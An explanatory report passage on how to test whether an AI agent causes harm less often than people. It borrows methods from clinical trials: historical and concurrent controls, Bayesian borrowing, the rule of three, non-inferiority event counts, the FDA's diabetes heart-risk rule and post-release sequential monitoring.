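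The code's security rules use a simpler comparison, exempting any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But as free models improve, the exemption covers increasingly capable models, even if nobody has shown that the free ones are safe. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and could then check how capable the exempt models have become.

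### What if a competitor is less careful?

Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to change its approach when competitors release potentially unsafe models. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

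The argument for such clauses resembles the argument for comparing an agent with whoever would otherwise do the work. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. It may also send customers to the less careful developer.

This argument assumes that the new model replaces the old one, but people can use both. Suppose each of five models helps with a dangerous request 10% of the time, and their refusals are independent. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is no more dangerous than those already available, but someone who tries all five gets help from at least one 41% of the time.

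A developer can also make its system much less safe while staying more protective than a competitor. If its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stop 90%, the developer could reduce its own to 91% and still be more protective, though nine times as many dangerous requests would succeed. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. A third developer could then use the weakened safeguards as its comparison.

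At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office told signatories of the code that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A stricter rule would require the developer to compare the total risk after the change with the risk at a fixed earlier date. OpenAI already uses fixed dates to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but its marginal-risk clause ties the strength of those safeguards to a competitor's latest release.

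## Can past records stand in for people working today?

The database company wants to know how often its engineers cause harm without AI, but they now use it in their work. The company has logs from three years ago, before it bought AI assistants, with 100 harmful errors in 100,000 changes. A baseline taken from past records like these is called a historical control. A concurrent control is measured at the same time as the agent and under the same conditions, for example by randomly assigning each new change to the agent or to an engineer.

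Historical controls are appealing because the records already exist and are often much larger than any a company could collect for a test. Unaided engineers would have to make about 100,000 more changes to produce another 100 harmful errors. A company that uses past records also doesn't have to ask anyone to work without AI, which many developers refuse to do.

### Pocock's six conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock listed six conditions for adding patients from an earlier trial to the control group of a new one. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) considered whether routine hospital records could meet these conditions. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to the company's logs.

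| Pocock's condition | Routine hospital records | Three-year-old engineering logs |
|---|---|---|
| The same, precisely defined treatment | Partly, because supporting care may differ | Partly, because other tools have changed |
| A recent study with the same entry requirements | No, though researchers can apply similar requirements afterwards | No, because nobody chose the changes for a test |
| The same method of evaluation | Not always, since some records miss up to 70% of deaths | Only if today's reviewers recheck the old changes |
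| Similar patients | Possible, but rarely exact | Unlikely if the agent gets mostly routine changes |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators | No | Yes, if the reviewers have stayed |
| No other reason to expect different results | Unlikely to be met completely | No, after three years of new procedures |

Pocock wanted to use past records to enlarge a randomised control group. A company that replaces the control group with old logs relies on past records much more heavily, because it has no current results to check them against.

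Few real data sets meet all six conditions. In *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) therefore replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how two studies differ. They apply these questions to cetuximab, a drug for bowel cancer. Its main trial had no standard-care group, so other researchers collected the records of 66 standard-care patients from three of the trial's largest hospitals. The choice of hospitals was sensible, but their publication did not describe the patients' characteristics and reported only how long they lived, while the trial mainly measured whether tumours shrank.

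### What changes between then and now

*The use of external controls* (Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues, 2022) describes several biases that arise when the control group comes from outside the trial. Most of these biases have a close equivalent in engineering logs.

Medical care improves over time, so comparing a new treatment's results with past patients' records usually makes the treatment look better than it is. A similar problem can arise with AI agents. Suppose the database company now has automatic backups that undo 40% of errors before they do harm. Unaided engineers would cause 6 harmful errors per 10,000 changes today instead of 10, without being any more careful. An agent that causes 8 would have a risk ratio of 0.8 compared with the old logs, but 1.33 compared with the same engineers today.

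Recording changes too, and this can make a new system look worse than it is. If reviewers used to catch 60% of harmful errors and now catch 90%, engineers who made 10 such errors had 6 recorded, while an agent that makes 8 in the same amount of work has an average of 7.2 recorded. The agent's recorded error rate is 20% higher than the engineers', although its true rate is 20% lower.

Past records may also count different people or events than current ones do. The FDA's draft guideline *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) gives the example of a genetic disorder that doctors once diagnosed from its symptoms and now often find earlier with a genetic test. Patients diagnosed earlier live longer after diagnosis even if their drug does nothing. Similarly, if the company used to log only substantial changes and now logs trivial edits too, the number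 of logged changes might double without any more errors. An agent as error-prone as the old engineers would then appear twice as safe.

A related mistake is immortal time bias. If a trial measures survival from when an earlier treatment fails, but includes only people who lived long enough to receive the new drug, nobody in the treated group can have died during the wait. The historical group includes people who died in that period, so the drug looks better than it is. An agent would look better than it is for the same reason if the company counted only the changes the agent finished and compared them with every change the engineers had started.

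The cases may also differ, for example when agents take the easy work. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as the size of each change or the age of each patient, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

Finally, a company that already knows the old results can choose the ones that make its agent look safest. If engineers caused 9, 10 and 12 harmful errors per 10,000 changes in three different years, an agent with a rate of 11 looks safe only when compared with the worst year. The FDA wants companies to choose the control group before the trial begins and to document every data source they looked at.

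### The constancy assumption

Any use of earlier results depends on the constancy assumption, that the comparator performs now as it did in the earlier studies. Fleming, Krause and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccine trials*, show how wrong a conclusion can be when this assumption fails. In their example, an established vaccine prevents 95% of cases over two months but only 88% over six. Researchers compare a new vaccine with the established one over six months, wrongly assuming that the established one still prevents 95%. If the new vaccine actually prevents 30% of cases, they will conclude that it prevents 71%.

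People given the new vaccine have 70% as many cases as unvaccinated people, and those given the established one have 12%, so cases are about 5.8 times as common with the new vaccine (0.70/0.12). The researchers multiply this ratio by the 5% they expect for the established vaccine and get 29%, which looks like 71% protection. The trial measured the ratio correctly, so the whole error comes from the old 5% figure.

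*An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) examined how the measured benefit of medical treatments varied with the year of publication, using 236 reviews that covered 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. The benefit tended to shrink over time in 58.5% of the reviews and to grow in the rest. The correlation with time was weak in 98 reviews, moderate in 70 and strong in 68.

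We can't tell from these numbers how often effects really stay constant. The median review contained only seven trials, and even if effects never changed, about half of all sets of seven would show at least a moderate correlation by chance. But chance alone should produce about as many increases as decreases, and more effects shrank than grew, which suggests that some of the decline is real.

Duro and colleagues also used the earlier trials in each review to predict the result of the latest one. They concluded that the latest trial's effect was about 12% smaller than predicted, though the confidence interval runs from 24% smaller to 1% larger. One reason may be that patients on placebo now do better, which leaves less room for a drug to help. Another may be that early estimates are often too high, because striking results are more likely to be published and followed up. A company that estimates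 the benefit of AI assistance from the first promising study may therefore set its margin too wide.

A company that relies on old logs has to assume that the error rate itself stays constant. This is a stronger assumption than the one in non-inferiority trials, where only the difference between a drug and a placebo has to stay constant. The automatic backups reduce the unaided error rate from 10 to 6 and the assisted rate from 5 to 3, but assistance still halves the number of errors. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, notes that reusing a randomised comparison usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than reusing one group's results.

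### Three years of drift

Suppose unaided engineers' error rate falls by 10% a year as procedures improve. After three years it is 0.9³ = 0.729 of what it was, so the old benchmark overstates today's rate by 37%. If past records show 10 harmful errors per 10,000 changes and an agent makes 8.5, its risk ratio against those records is 0.85, which makes it look 15% safer. Its ratio against unaided engineers today is 0.85/0.729 ≈ 1.17, so it is actually 17% more dangerous. The comparison with past records starts to give the wrong answer after about a year and a half, when the engineers' error rate falls below the agent's. Collecting more data on the agent makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the outdated benchmark.

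The company could correct for the trend if it knew the annual rate of improvement. But if that rate might be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the agent's true ratio could be from 0.99 to 1.38.

A more cautious approach is to turn the old data into a fixed threshold that allows for the fastest plausible improvement. At 15% a year, the unaided rate would now be 6.1 per 10,000, so the company could require the agent's upper confidence bound to be below that. Cancer researchers do something similar when they test a drug without a control group. Burger and colleagues report that researchers often require tumours to respond in 20% of patients, because tumours hardly ever shrink without treatment.

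An agent with a rate of 2 could easily pass such a test, while one with a rate of 5.5 would need an enormous amount of data. Old records are therefore most useful for detecting very large differences. Peto and Pike accepted in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. But if the question is whether an agent is about as safe as people, a few years of drift in the human baseline can easily determine the answer.

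*Automated vehicles* gives Britain's target of cutting road casualties by 65% by 2035, from a 2022–2024 baseline. This implies a fall of about 8.4% a year from 2023, the middle of the baseline period. If casualties fall on schedule and traffic stays constant, a benchmark from 2023 will be about 30% too high in 2026 and 84% too high in 2030.

However, the target is for the number of casualties, not the rate per mile. If traffic grows by 15%, meeting it would require a 70% fall in casualties per mile, and if traffic shrinks by 15%, a 59% fall would be enough. The count also includes any casualties that automated vehicles cause. Suppose that in 2035, with total traffic unchanged, they drive a fifth of all miles at 15% of the baseline casualty rate. Britain could then meet its target with human drivers at 40% of the baseline rate instead of 35%. A regulator therefore can't just lower the human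 benchmark in line with the target, and has to measure how human drivers' crash rate per mile changes.

### Giving old data less weight

A company can combine old and new data, giving the old data less weight. Suppose it persuades some engineers to make 20,000 changes without AI, and they cause 15 harmful errors, or 7.5 per 10,000. This sample is too small to give a precise rate, so the company wants to add the 100 errors in 100,000 changes from its old logs.

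The simplest method is a power prior, which multiplies the weight of every old observation by a number α between 0 and 1. In this example, the estimated error rate is approximately:

(15 + 100α) / (20,000 + 100,000α)

| Weight of old data (α) | Estimated unaided rate per 10,000 | Approximate 95% interval | Risk ratio of an agent with a rate of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 7.5 | 4.2 to 12.4 | 1.13 |
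| 0.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 12.3 | 1.02 |
| 1 (count it fully) | 9.6 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 0.89 |

If errors have fallen by 10% a year, the true rate is 7.3. Counting the old data fully gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. α also determines whether the agent looks safer or more dangerous than people, so the company has to choose α before seeing the results.

A fixed α gives old data the same weight no matter how much they differ from the new data. Other methods reduce the weight when the difference is large, an approach the FDA calls dynamic discounting. One of them, a mixture prior, starts with a probability that the old data still apply and updates it as new results arrive.

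Suppose the company starts with a 50% probability that the old data still apply, and assumes that otherwise the error rate could be almost anything. After 15 errors in 20,000 new changes, that probability rises to about 70%, even though the old data are out of date. The new sample is so small that 15 errors are consistent with the old rate, which predicts 20. With 146 errors in 200,000 new changes, the probability falls to about 33%, but by then the company has enough new data to manage without the old data.

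A meta-analytic predictive prior predicts the next rate from the average and spread of the rates in several earlier data sets. If those rates varied widely, the prediction is vague and the old data get little weight. The standard version assumes that the order of the data sets doesn't matter, which is false when errors fall steadily. From yearly rates of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.3, it would predict around 8.6, with a wide range, although the trend points to 6.6.

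Statisticians can add a time trend to the model. The FDA describes two cancer trials, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise, that test a series of drugs and use such models to include data from earlier control patients. But these trials also have current control patients, so researchers can check whether the earlier data still apply.

Weighting can't fully solve the problem even with current controls. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* (Jesse, Uschner and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that also adjust for differences between patients. They note that researchers can't gain statistical power from old data and still strictly control the rate of false positives. Adjusting for patient differences also can't directly remove the effects of changes in care. If a company has no current unaided results, even the best dynamic method has nothing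 to compare the logs with, so it can't detect that they are out of date.

### What the FDA accepts

The FDA has approved drugs on the basis of historical controls, but its 2023 draft guidance warns that an external control group is unlikely to provide credible evidence in many situations. The agency considers differences between time periods difficult to correct with statistics alone, and it advises against using an external control to show non-inferiority. A company would be doing this if it compared its agent with old logs to claim that the agent is "not unacceptably worse than people."

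The 2026 draft is more open to using old data to supplement a current control group. It mentions a proposed non-inferiority trial in children with multiple sclerosis that would reuse earlier results for the established drug. A company that wants to reuse data should explain why the data are relevant, considering how recent they are and whether care has changed since. It should also simulate what would happen if the old and new results disagreed.

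Neither document appears to have been finalised, and the FDA's practice is less clear than its drafts. In 2026 BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls* reported that the agency had encouraged developers of cell and gene therapies to consider external controls, but that its changes of position left companies unsure what it would accept. Rare diseases are the best case for an exception, because there may be too few patients for a normal trial. A company whose engineers make thousands of changes a week has enough current work for its assisted comparator, though it may not have enough for the unaided one.

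### How HIV researchers replaced the placebo group

Researchers testing drugs to prevent HIV infection have the same difficulty as a company with no unaided engineers. Because several effective preventive drugs exist, giving some participants only a placebo is no longer ethical. Comparing a new drug only with an existing one requires very large trials and a margin that is hard to justify. *Promising results of HIV prevention trials highlight the benefits of collaboration* (Schaefer, Donaldson and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators, companies, academics and affected communities agreed on another way to estimate the infection rate without treatment.

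The researchers test for HIV in every volunteer who is not taking preventive drugs. Those who have it get a further antibody test, which indicates whether the infection is recent. Suppose 7,500 people are uninfected, 90 have a recent infection, and infections count as recent for half a year. The background rate is about 90/(7,500 × 0.5), or 2.4 infections per 100 people per year. The real calculation also corrects for older infections that the test wrongly classifies as recent. People with HIV are referred for care, and uninfected people can join the trial, where everyone receives an active drug.

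Two large trials, PURPOSE 1 and PURPOSE 2, used this method to test lenacapavir, an injection given every six months. PURPOSE 1 enrolled young women in South Africa and Uganda, and PURPOSE 2 enrolled men and gender-diverse people who have sex with men in seven countries. Both also randomly assigned some participants to an established daily pill.

| Infections per 100 people per year | PURPOSE 1 | PURPOSE 2 |
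|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate without preventive drugs | 2.41 | 2.37 |
| Daily pill | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| Lenacapavir | 0 | 0.10 |

None of the 2,134 women given lenacapavir in PURPOSE 1 became infected. *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025) reports that in PURPOSE 2 the drug prevented 96% of infections compared with the background rate, with an interval of 82% to 99%. *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir* reports that in July 2025 the EMA recommended approving it.

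The effect was so large that a moderate error in the background rate would hardly have mattered. The method was much less informative about the PURPOSE 1 group given a newer daily pill, which many participants did not take regularly. The infection rate in that group was 16% below the background estimate, but the interval ran from 45% below to 28% above. A tester would be just as uncertain about an agent that is only slightly safer or more dangerous than people.

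The estimate is also reliable only if the people screened have the same risk of infection as those who join the trial, and if their willingness to be tested does not depend on whether they have HIV. If people who suspect a recent infection are especially keen to be tested, the estimated background rate will be too high and the drug will look more effective than it is. *Estimation of the counterfactual HIV incidence in the PURPOSE trials* (Kelley, Matovu Kiweewa and colleagues, 2025) has since recalculated the background rates using different assumptions and additional methods.

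### An equivalent for unaided work

The background rate in the HIV trials is an estimate for people living in the same places at the time of the trial, not a historical control. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be the error rate of people who are about to receive AI assistants. A company could introduce the assistants one team at a time and count the errors of the teams still waiting. If it chose the order at random, these teams would be a fair sample. If the most enthusiastic or skilled teams went first, the remaining engineers might be unusually error-prone, and the agent would look safer than it is.

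A company can measure the unaided rate only while some teams are still waiting for an assistant, whereas HIV researchers can keep finding people who don't take preventive drugs. The company should take this measurement while it is introducing the assistant, even if it has no agent to test yet. The result would gradually become a historical control too, but the company could record the tasks, tools and review methods in enough detail for a later tester to judge what had changed.

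Companies that missed this chance have weaker options, such as studying how engineers work during AI outages. But engineers' error rate may fall during an outage because they postpone risky changes until the service returns, or rise because they are out of practice. Outages are better evidence of how safely the company can cope without AI than of how people worked before they had it.

Today's reviewers could also recheck a sample of old changes, mixed with new ones and with dates and names removed. This corrects for differences in how strictly past and current reviewers count errors, but the work itself may still differ.

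A company could also estimate its engineers' unaided error rate from their current rate with assistance. If an earlier randomised study found that assistance halves errors, and assisted engineers now cause 3 errors per 10,000 changes, the unaided rate should be about 6. This method accounts for improvements, such as backups, that help engineers equally with or without assistance. But if the assistant has improved since the study, the old ratio understates how many errors the engineers would make without it.

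The lenacapavir trials compared the new drug with both an established pill and an estimate of what would happen without treatment. A company could likewise randomly assign changes to the agent or to assisted engineers, and separately use one of these methods to estimate the rate for unaided engineers. If it can make only one good comparison, it should choose the assisted engineers, because they would do the work if the agent didn't.

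Old records can also show that a control group did unusually badly, which Peto and Pike considered a reason for suspicion. If the assisted engineers cause 12 harmful errors per 10,000 changes during the test instead of 5, the company should find out whether the engineers had their usual tools and enough time before it concludes that the agent is safer.

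## How much testing shows that a rare harm is rare enough?

Testing an agent on 1,000 database changes and finding no harmful errors barely distinguishes an agent that causes 8 such errors per 10,000 changes from assisted engineers, who cause 5. The agent would complete all 1,000 without a harmful error about 45% of the time, and the engineers about 61% of the time. The amount of testing the company needs depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how close to the comparator the agent has to be.

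### The rule of three

Suppose each change has the same small probability *p* of a harmful error, and errors are independent. The probability that an agent completes *n* changes without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It credits the formula to Hanley and advises using it for more than 30 patients.

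An agent needs to make about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 changes without an error to show that its error rate is below 5 per 10,000. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million. These figures assume a 5% chance of passing an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit. With the 2.5% chance used for non-inferiority tests, the numerator rises from 3 to 3.7, so the first figure rises from 6,000 to about 7,400.

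A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. The company can allow a few errors if it runs a longer test:

| Harmful errors allowed | Changes needed to show a rate below 5 per 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2.5 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 33,900 | 77% | Over 99% |

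The company has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 6,000 changes and moves down a row whenever the agent makes an error, a dangerous agent gets several chances to pass.

A clean record also depends on how hard someone looked for harm, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out. If reviewers notice only half of all harmful errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n* and the company needs 12,000 clean changes.

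The rule works badly for comparisons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use it to compare two options may mix methods and get incoherent results. For example, an agent with no errors in 600 changes has an upper bound of 50 errors per 10,000 changes, while engineers with 50 errors in 100,000 changes have an upper bound of about 6.3 per 10,000. The agent looks about eight times as dangerous, although it has made no errors and the difference may only reflect less testing.

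The same paper warns that when several upper bounds are combined, their overestimates accumulate. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the agent completes 6,000 separate tests of each step without an error. At 95% confidence, the bound for each step is about 5 errors per 10,000, so adding the ten bounds gives 50 errors per 10,000 jobs. But if the ten error rates added up to 5 per 10,000, the agent would have only a 5% chance of passing every test. The correct bound for the whole job is therefore 5 errors per 10,000 jobs.

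### 275 million miles

The best-known application of this reasoning is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

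Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because the number of deaths needed stays the same.

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Peter Bishop, 2016) suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, which it estimates would cut the distance to about 1 million miles. The rule of three gives 1.6 million miles for the rate of reported crashes, or 0.8 million if we include Kalra and Paddock's estimate of unreported ones. The shorter distance makes the test practical, but counting crashes doesn't show whether deaths are rare enough, because a car that crashes less often could still have deadlier crashes.

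Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes that such long distances are needed, even for fatal crashes. He calculates that validating a "Vision Zero" target would typically take only millions of miles in California, the United States and China. Driving that far without a death can't be sufficient evidence by itself, since American drivers would cover 5 million miles without a death about 95% of the time. His estimate for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes.

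### How many events does a comparison need?

Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known. If a company has to measure people and the agent at the same time, both counts vary by chance, and the precision of the comparison depends on the total number of harmful events.

Suppose the agent and the engineers make equal numbers of changes and have the same true error rate. If they cause *D* harmful errors in total, each causes about *D*/2. The standard error of the logarithm of their risk ratio is approximately:

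√(2/*D* + 2/*D*) = 2/√*D*

The agent passes if the upper confidence bound is below the margin *M*. The company wants only a small chance of passing an agent that is exactly at the margin, and a large chance of passing one that is as safe as the engineers. The distance between a ratio of 1 and the margin, ln *M*, therefore has to cover two allowances for chance, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each measured in standard errors:

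ln *M* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × 2/√*D*

*D* = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln *M*)²

If the test has a 2.5% chance of passing an agent at the margin, *z*₁ is 1.96. If it has a 90% chance of passing an equally safe agent (the test's power), *z*₂ is 1.28. The numerator is then about 42.

| Ratio margin | Harmful errors needed, both groups together | Changes needed if both rates are 10 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 122,000 |
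| 1.5 | 256 | 256,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 611,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1,265,000 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 4,627,000 |

The table shows that the number of events needed rises steeply as the margin approaches 1 and less additional harm is allowed. How much additional harm is acceptable is a separate judgement.

### The FDA's two-stage rule for diabetes drugs

In 2007 an analysis of 42 trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone increased the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Companies had won approval for such drugs mainly by showing that they lowered blood sugar, in trials too small to reveal much about heart risk. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) responded with a two-stage rule. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper confidence bound for the drug's risk ratio was below 1.8. If the bound was above 1.3, the company could generally sell the drug but had to run another trial to show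 that it was below 1.3.

By the formula above, the first stage requires 122 events and the second 611. Patients could therefore get a promising drug once the company had collected about a fifth of the evidence, while it gathered the rest. Companies planned their trials around these numbers. A trial of injected semaglutide was designed to record at least 122 events, and one of liraglutide at least 611.

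The FDA added that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. Such a result would take about 480 events and have an interval of 1.25 to 1.8. The drug would meet the first limit even though the trials had shown that it raised the risk.

The rule led to far more evidence. In a background document for its advisers, the FDA (2018) compared the heart events available for three drugs in 2008 with those in the later trials. The ratios in the last two columns are calculated from the event formula, assuming equal-sized groups and 90% power.

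| Drug | Events in 2008 | Events in the later trial | Ratio that could be excluded in 2008 | Ratio that could be excluded later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 | 2.9 | 1.20 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 | 4.6 | 1.30 |

By 2018 companies had completed eight trials under the rule. None found an increase in the main measure of heart risk, and some found a reduction. *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* credits these unexpected benefits with helping to change treatment guidelines. The trials also found possible harms that the thresholds did not cover, including more hospital admissions for heart failure with saxagliptin and more amputations with canagliflozin. The rule required testing on a large scale, and companies had enrolled more than 160,000 patients, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart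 Failure*.

Pink Sheet (2018) reported that the FDA's advisers were essentially unanimous in wanting to drop the 1.8 and 1.3 "goalposts". The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the rule because none of the trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. It instead asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients should have heart disease. Companies would have to rule out a specific level of risk only if there was reason for concern.

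If a harm never occurs in 4,000 patient-years, the rule of three puts its rate below 7.5 per 10,000 patient-years. That much testing is useful for new and unusual harms, but weak protection against a modest increase in a common one. Patients on placebo in the liraglutide trial had 3.9 heart events per 100 patient-years. At that rate, 4,000 patient-years on a drug and 4,000 on placebo would produce about 310 events, half the number needed to rule out a ratio of 1.3. Most trials would produce fewer, because the liraglutide patients were at unusually high risk.

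Relaxing the rule was reasonable after eight reassuring results, but those eight drugs came from only three classes. Similarly, a regulator that had seen several safe agents would have good reason to test a closely related agent less, but much weaker reason to do so for an agent built differently.

### When the comparator improves

If the agent and the engineers both cause 10 errors per 10,000 changes, it takes about 611,000 changes, half by each, to show that the agent's error rate is less than 1.3 times the engineers'. If better tools halve both rates, a test of the same size produces only about 306 errors, and can only show that the agent's rate is less than 1.45 times the engineers'. The company would have to double the test to 1.22 million changes to restore the 1.3 limit.

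| Error rate of both groups, per 10,000 | Errors in 611,000 changes | Ratio the test can exclude | Additional errors this ratio allows, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 611 | 1.30 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 306 | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 153 | 1.69 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 61 | 2.29 | 1.3 |

As both error rates fall, a test of the same size gets worse at ruling out a given ratio between them, but better at ruling out a given number of additional errors. If the margin is a fixed difference between the rates, halving both rates halves the number of changes the company needs. A regulator who keeps the ratio fixed as people improve therefore has to accept larger and larger tests. If the regulator lets the ratio widen instead, they should state the limit in advance so that a company can't use the difficulty of testing as an excuse for a worse agent.

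Diabetes researchers partly avoided this problem by enrolling sicker patients, as the FDA had asked them to. *Cardiovascular and mortality events in type 2 diabetes cardiovascular outcomes trials* (Vetrone, Zaccardi and colleagues, 2018) examined the control groups of 26 trials conducted between 1961 and 2015. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of non-fatal heart attacks fell by 28% every five years and the rate of non-fatal strokes by 40%. Yet the unadjusted combined rate of heart deaths, heart attacks and strokes rose by 57% every five years. Later trials included more people who had already had a heart attack.

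The database company could do the same by testing mostly difficult changes. Unaided engineers cause 55 errors per 10,000 of these. At that rate, 611 errors would take only 111,000 changes. But an agent could match people on difficult changes and still be much worse on routine ones, where people rarely make mistakes, so the company would have to test routine changes separately.

### Why a much safer agent is easier to approve

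The event formula assumes that the agent and the engineers are equally safe. If the agent's true risk ratio is *R*, the formula becomes:

*D* = (1 + *R*)²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / [*R*(ln *M* − ln *R*)²]

A safer agent needs less testing because the ratio of its error rate to the engineers' is further below the margin. With a margin of 1.3, an agent as safe as the engineers (a ratio of 1) needs about 611 events, while one that is 20% safer needs about 181. One that is twice as safe (a ratio of 0.5) needs about 52, which would take roughly 69,000 changes if the engineers cause 10 errors per 10,000.

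A trial of semaglutide pills shows the effect. It was planned for 122 events, enough to exclude a ratio of 1.8, and recorded 137, with 61 among patients on the drug and 76 among those on placebo. The measured ratio was 0.79, with an interval of 0.57 to 1.11. That interval also excluded 1.3, with less than a quarter of the 611 events that a drug only as safe as placebo would have needed. But it included 1, so the trial did not show that the pill protects the heart. NEJM Clinician reports that the FDA approved the pill for that purpose in October 2025, after another trial of nearly 10,000 patients.

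### A vaccine trial designed around one rare harm

Sometimes a single harm from an earlier product determines how large a test must be. In 1999 the manufacturer of the first American rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after doctors linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The developers of a replacement knew that an ordinary trial of a few thousand infants would miss a risk that small.

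*Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reported a trial of 68,038 infants, half of whom received the vaccine and half a placebo. Within 42 days of any dose, there were 6 cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and 5 in the placebo group. The estimated risk ratio was 1.6, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.4.

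So even a trial of 68,000 infants could not exclude a sixfold increase. The trial's design allowed for this by requiring only that the upper bound on the relative risk be 10 or less. The timing of the cases was more reassuring. The old vaccine had been most dangerous shortly after the first dose, and no infant who received the new one had intussusception within 42 days of that dose. By the rule of three, no cases among about 34,000 infants implies a rate below 0.9 per 10,000.

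A smaller risk became apparent only after millions of infants had received the vaccine. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014) estimated 1.5 additional cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants given a first dose. At that rate, about half an additional case would be expected in the original trial, so it had almost no chance of detecting the risk.

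### Monitoring after release

During the rotavirus trial, an independent committee checked each new case against limits set in advance, so that it could stop the trial quickly if the vaccine was dangerous. A company can monitor an agent in the same way after release, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, repeating it as each of ten equal batches of data comes in raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and with enough checks one becomes almost certain.

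One solution is to require stronger evidence at each check. In the 1970s, Stuart Pocock calculated how strong that evidence must be. With five equally spaced checks, each must use a significance level of about 1.6% to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Another solution lets the company check the results after every change. Suppose it wants to know whether the agent's error rate is an acceptable 5 per 10,000 changes or an unacceptable 10. It calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the results so far would be at the higher rate than at the lower one. Each harmful error doubles the ratio, and roughly every 1,400 changes without one halve it. The company raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 5 per 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long monitoring continues.

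| Changes so far | Errors expected at the acceptable rate | Errors expected at the unacceptable rate | Errors that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 50 | 41 |

If the agent's true rate is 10 from the start, the alarm comes after about 17,000 changes on average. But if an agent works well for a year and then gets worse, its good record delays the alarm. The company can avoid this delay by never letting the ratio fall below 1. False alarms will then occur eventually, so the company has to control how often they happen rather than the chance that one ever happens.

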